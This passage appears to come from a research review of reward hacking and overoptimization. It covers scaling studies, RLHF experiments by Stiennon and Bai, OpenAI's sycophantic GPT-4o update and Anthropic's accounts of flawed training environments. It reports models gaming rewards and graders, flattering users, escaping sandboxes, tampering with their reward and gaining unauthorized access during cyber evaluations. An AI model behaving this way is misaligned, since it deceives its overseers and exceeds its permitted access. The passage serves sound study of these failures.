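Larger models may respond to a flaw differently from smaller ones, as the highway policies did. After the contaminated fine-tuning, Khalifa's 3- and 4-billion-parameter models stayed below 20% hacking, while several larger ones went far higher. But Llama 3.2 3B reached about 80% when cheating examples made up 5% or more of a smaller dataset. One of the two models that cheated without fine-tuning also had 3 billion parameters, and it tended to change the target number. A forecast based on that model would have tracked a different exploit from the one the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model used.

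Li found that a prompt allowing the model to optimize for any scoring pattern had opposite effects on two sizes of Llama 3.2. The 1-billion-parameter version reached the hacking threshold at step 64 without that permission and at step 51 with it. The 3-billion-parameter version reached it at step 66 without permission and didn't reach it within 100 steps with permission. Li gives only one result per condition, so chance may explain part of the difference.

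SimHack is the only one of these studies that fits a model to small runs and checks its predictions on larger ones, and it tests a single jump from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters within one model family. The method also depends on the small model finding the exploit, because if the reference runs contain no hacking, the simulator has no data on how it spreads. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model failed to find many types of exploit even after fine-tuning on examples of other types.

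## Human judgements and deployed models

In most of the experiments so far, a reward model, a judge model or an exact calculation served as the ground truth. Researchers at OpenAI in 2020 and Anthropic in 2022 used human judgements instead, before Gao and colleagues published their scaling laws. Since then, both companies have described flawed rewards that shaped models they had released or were preparing to release.

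### Summaries that people stopped liking

Stiennon and colleagues wanted to know how far they could optimize against a reward model before its scores became useless. They used PPO with different KL penalties to train several policies against an earlier version of their reward model. That version had 1.3 billion parameters and had learned from about 47,000 comparisons. Lowering the penalty from 0.10 to 0.05, for example, raised the KL divergence from 3.8 to 19.0 nats. Labellers then chose between each policy's summaries and human-written ones.

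Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores corresponded to lower human preference. Gao and colleagues later found the same rise and fall with a gold reward model, so the pattern isn't an artefact of using a model as the judge. But the human test covers only one reward model and a handful of policies, which is too little to test a formula.

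The team published summaries from a policy that had moved about 250 nats from its starting point. In nearly all of them, somebody "stubbornly" does something that is "negatively effecting" some part of life, and the summary ends with a plea such as "pls halp". The summaries still give the rough gist of each post.

Another of the team's tests may explain the pleas. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice, the researchers added "What should I do?" to the human-written summaries. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the question higher about 66% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter one did so only about 25% of the time. These were probably the final reward models rather than the earlier version that led to the pleas, so the connection is a guess. If it is right, a simple audit before training could have revealed the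 direction of the drift, though not how far the policy could go before labellers objected.

Stiennon and colleagues also measured on-policy accuracy using human labellers, which few later studies have done. The table shows how often each judge agreed with a labeller about pairs of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter policy, before and after reinforcement learning. ROUGE is an older automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary.

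| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| 6.7B reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| 1.3B reward model | 67.5% | 57.4% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |

The reward models became less accurate on the optimized policy's summaries, and ROUGE became no better than chance. The labellers also agreed less with one another, although the measured agreement has a standard error of about six points. The optimized summaries may have been harder to tell apart, so the lower accuracy alone doesn't show that the policy had exploited the reward model.

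Labellers also judged best-of-n and PPO summaries to be about equally good when their average proxy reward was the same, even though PPO had moved further from the starting policy. This agrees with the later finding that the two methods are more comparable at equal proxy reward than at equal KL divergence. The team mentions the result but did not publish the data.

### Scoring with a second reward model

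Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) looked for a cheaper check in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They had about 140,000 comparisons in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful or more harmful of two replies. They split these in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and optimized policies against one model while scoring them with the other. The policies and reward models came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

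In Bai and colleagues' experiment, the reward model used in training and a second reward model gave similar scores until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first model gave higher scores than the second, and the gap widened. Larger reward models were more robust to optimization, as Gao and colleagues also found later. The widening gap is weaker evidence of overoptimization than a fall in quality would be.

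They call the experiments inconclusive because the two reward models may fail in the same way. This is a serious limitation, since both learned from the same crowdworkers' judgements of the same language models. For example, the crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. Both reward models could learn to reward such links, and comparing their scores would not reveal the mistake. The method is still attractive because it needs no gold reward or new labels, but a designer has to train the policy before the gap can appear.

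Bai and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare snapshots of their final policies. The policies improved, but by much less than the reward model predicted. The team found three possible reasons:

- **Different conversations.** During training, the reward model scored a single reply to an existing conversation. In the human test, the models being compared wrote every reply in the conversation.
- **Gaps that don't add up.** If one snapshot beats a second by two points and the second beats a third by two points, the first should beat the third 98% of the time. The true figure may be lower, even if both two-point gaps are accurate.
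- **Errors in the reward model.** The policy may have learned to write replies that the reward model overrates.

When the team scored the crowdworkers' actual conversations, a significant part of the discrepancy between predicted and actual human preferences disappeared. Someone who had only those two measures would have attributed all of it to overoptimization.

The failure was clearer at an earlier stage of the project, when many policies gave the same exaggerated answer to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The researchers compared the policy's scores with those in the training comparisons and found that its harmlessness score was in the upper tail, where the reward model had seen few examples, while its helpfulness score was still in the ordinary range. They concluded that they had overoptimized harmlessness, and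 they partly fixed the problem by training on more requests for help.

That comparison needs no labels, and a designer could repeat it throughout a run. It shows when a reward model is scoring unfamiliar replies, but not whether the scores are wrong.

Bai and colleagues also tried periodically replacing the reward model, a strategy whose benefit Gao and colleagues later estimated with their formula. For about five weeks, they collected comparisons from newly optimized policies and retrained their reward models roughly weekly. To separate the effect of newer data from that of more data, they tested two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One contained only early data, and the other was an even mix of early data, best-of-n data and data from optimized policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed data.

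The final reward model's accuracy also fell as the policies improved, from 74% on the early comparisons to 70% on those from best-of-n and 67% on those from optimized policies.

### The GPT-4o update

The people in these experiments worked for the researchers, who used their judgements to measure how good the replies were. For GPT-4o, ordinary users' reactions became part of the reward. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days after the April 2025 release, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

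According to OpenAI's longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

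OpenAI calls this an early assessment. It didn't publish the weights of the reward signals or an experiment that removed one change at a time. Lambert's explanation, that the user ratings overpowered the main rewards, is therefore plausible but more definite than the published evidence supports.

A useful signal can cause this kind of failure. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. The main reward gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while a signal based on user ratings gives the candid reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

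| Weight of the user signal | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The combined reward still favours candour when the user signal has a weight of 40%, but at 50% training would push the policy towards flattery. The user signal could be right about most other replies, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Neither a high average accuracy nor an audit of the main reward alone would therefore reveal the problem.

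The offline evaluations that had looked good before release covered areas such as mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI decided that users' favourable reaction in a small trial outweighed the testers' unease.

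The user trial was much weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI's trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the update had trained the model partly on such ratings. To the extent that the trial relied on these ratings, it scored the policy with the same proxy reward used in training, so a good result was to be expected whether or not the replies had improved.

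OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and had research under way on mirroring and emotional reliance. Such a test would probably have caught the problem, because the change was obvious to the company within two days of the full release. But it would have detected the fault only after the model was trained. To forecast the fault, OpenAI would have had to score candid and flattering replies with the combined reward before training, and neither account mentions such a check.

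Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems such as deception, hallucination or an unsuitable personality could now block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let some users try new models early. These measures all examine a model after training. The company also said it would change the objective, by revising how it uses feedback to put more weight on users' long-term satisfaction.

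### Flaws found partway through training

Other reward flaws were found before release but well into training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several in the company's reinforcement-learning environments, which each combine a task, the software in which the model attempts it, and a reward. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in 2025, tended to hack its rewards, and Anthropic didn't detect this until late in training. The company then built tools to monitor for reward hacking.

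In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model also piled up disclaimers and caveats to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model learned this behaviour, and changed the environments.

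The honesty reward resembles the medical rubrics discussed earlier, which rewarded policies for adding material more than they penalized errors in it. Anthropic learned of the problem by watching the run. An audit could have tested for it by adding needless caveats to an honest answer, but only if someone had already thought of caveats as an exploit.

By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those environments for reward hacking, broken tasks or faulty configuration. During checks before training, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, and some flawed environments went undetected.

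Anthropic then tested the effect of leaving such flaws in place. It trained an Opus-class model (a large model in the Claude family) on 80 real environments that a model had hacked during training or a review had found hackable. In simulated tests, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and attacked other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree.

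This experiment shows that a flawed reward can cause damage well beyond the task it scores. A gold reward for that task, or a scaling law fitted to it, wouldn't measure that damage. The experiment doesn't show how much damage a few hackable environments would do in an ordinary run, because Anthropic chose all 80 environments for their flaws. Another language model simulated the results of the model's actions, so the model might have behaved differently with real systems.

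METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly to be trying to learn how an evaluation's scorer worked.

Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to real systems in four incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic later assessed three of them in depth and the fourth only preliminarily. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a faulty configuration had left it open. The company had seen milder forms of the same recklessness and biased reasoning before, but its pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. It had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs of both simulation and reality.

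Anthropic has since built such a test. In a simulated version, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The test can reproduce the failure because its designers already knew what had gone wrong.

These incidents are good evidence of a gap in testing but weaker evidence about the objective, because it is less clear that a flawed reward caused them. Anthropic's August post suggests that flawed environments contributed to the incidents, but the later assessment found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Such reasoning appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding it.

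### The cases nobody hears about

Published failures show that existing checks can miss a problem, but not how often a given check works, because companies rarely publish the failures they prevented or the warnings that turned out to be false.

Publicly known failures can give a misleading picture of a test's accuracy, because which failures occur depends on whether the company acted on the test. Suppose a company plans 100 updates, ten of which would cause harm, and a test flags eight of those ten along with 12 of the 90 harmless ones. If the company withholds every flagged update, the public hears only of the two harmful updates that passed, so the test looks useless even though it caught 80% of the harmful updates. If the company releases everything, the public hears of ten failures, eight of which the test had flagged, but not of the 12 false alarms, so the test looks excellent.

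The expert testers' unease about GPT-4o is a warning of this second kind, and it is known because OpenAI overrode it and regretted doing so. It is unknown how often testers feel the same about updates that turn out well. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, says that odd models are common and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with one. If so, blocking every release that feels slightly off could stop many harmless updates. OpenAI sensibly decided to take such impressions more seriously, but a single case can't determine how much weight they deserve.

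Anthropic's figure of more than 10% is unusual because it covers a whole set of environments, not just those that caused problems. It still doesn't give a hit rate, because Anthropic doesn't report how many warnings were mistaken, how many flawed environments its monitors missed, or how many of the flagged environments would have changed a model's behaviour. Anthropic also notes in a study of automated alignment research that some failures may be so rare or recent that no benchmark for them exists.

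Even counting failures takes a deliberate search. Anthropic found three of its four incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and discovered the fourth only while preparing material for an independent investigation by METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case of similar severity. A search on this scale gives a reasonable count of known kinds of failure. To calculate a predictor's hit rate, Anthropic would also need a record of the predictor's output for each objective before training, including those that never caused trouble.
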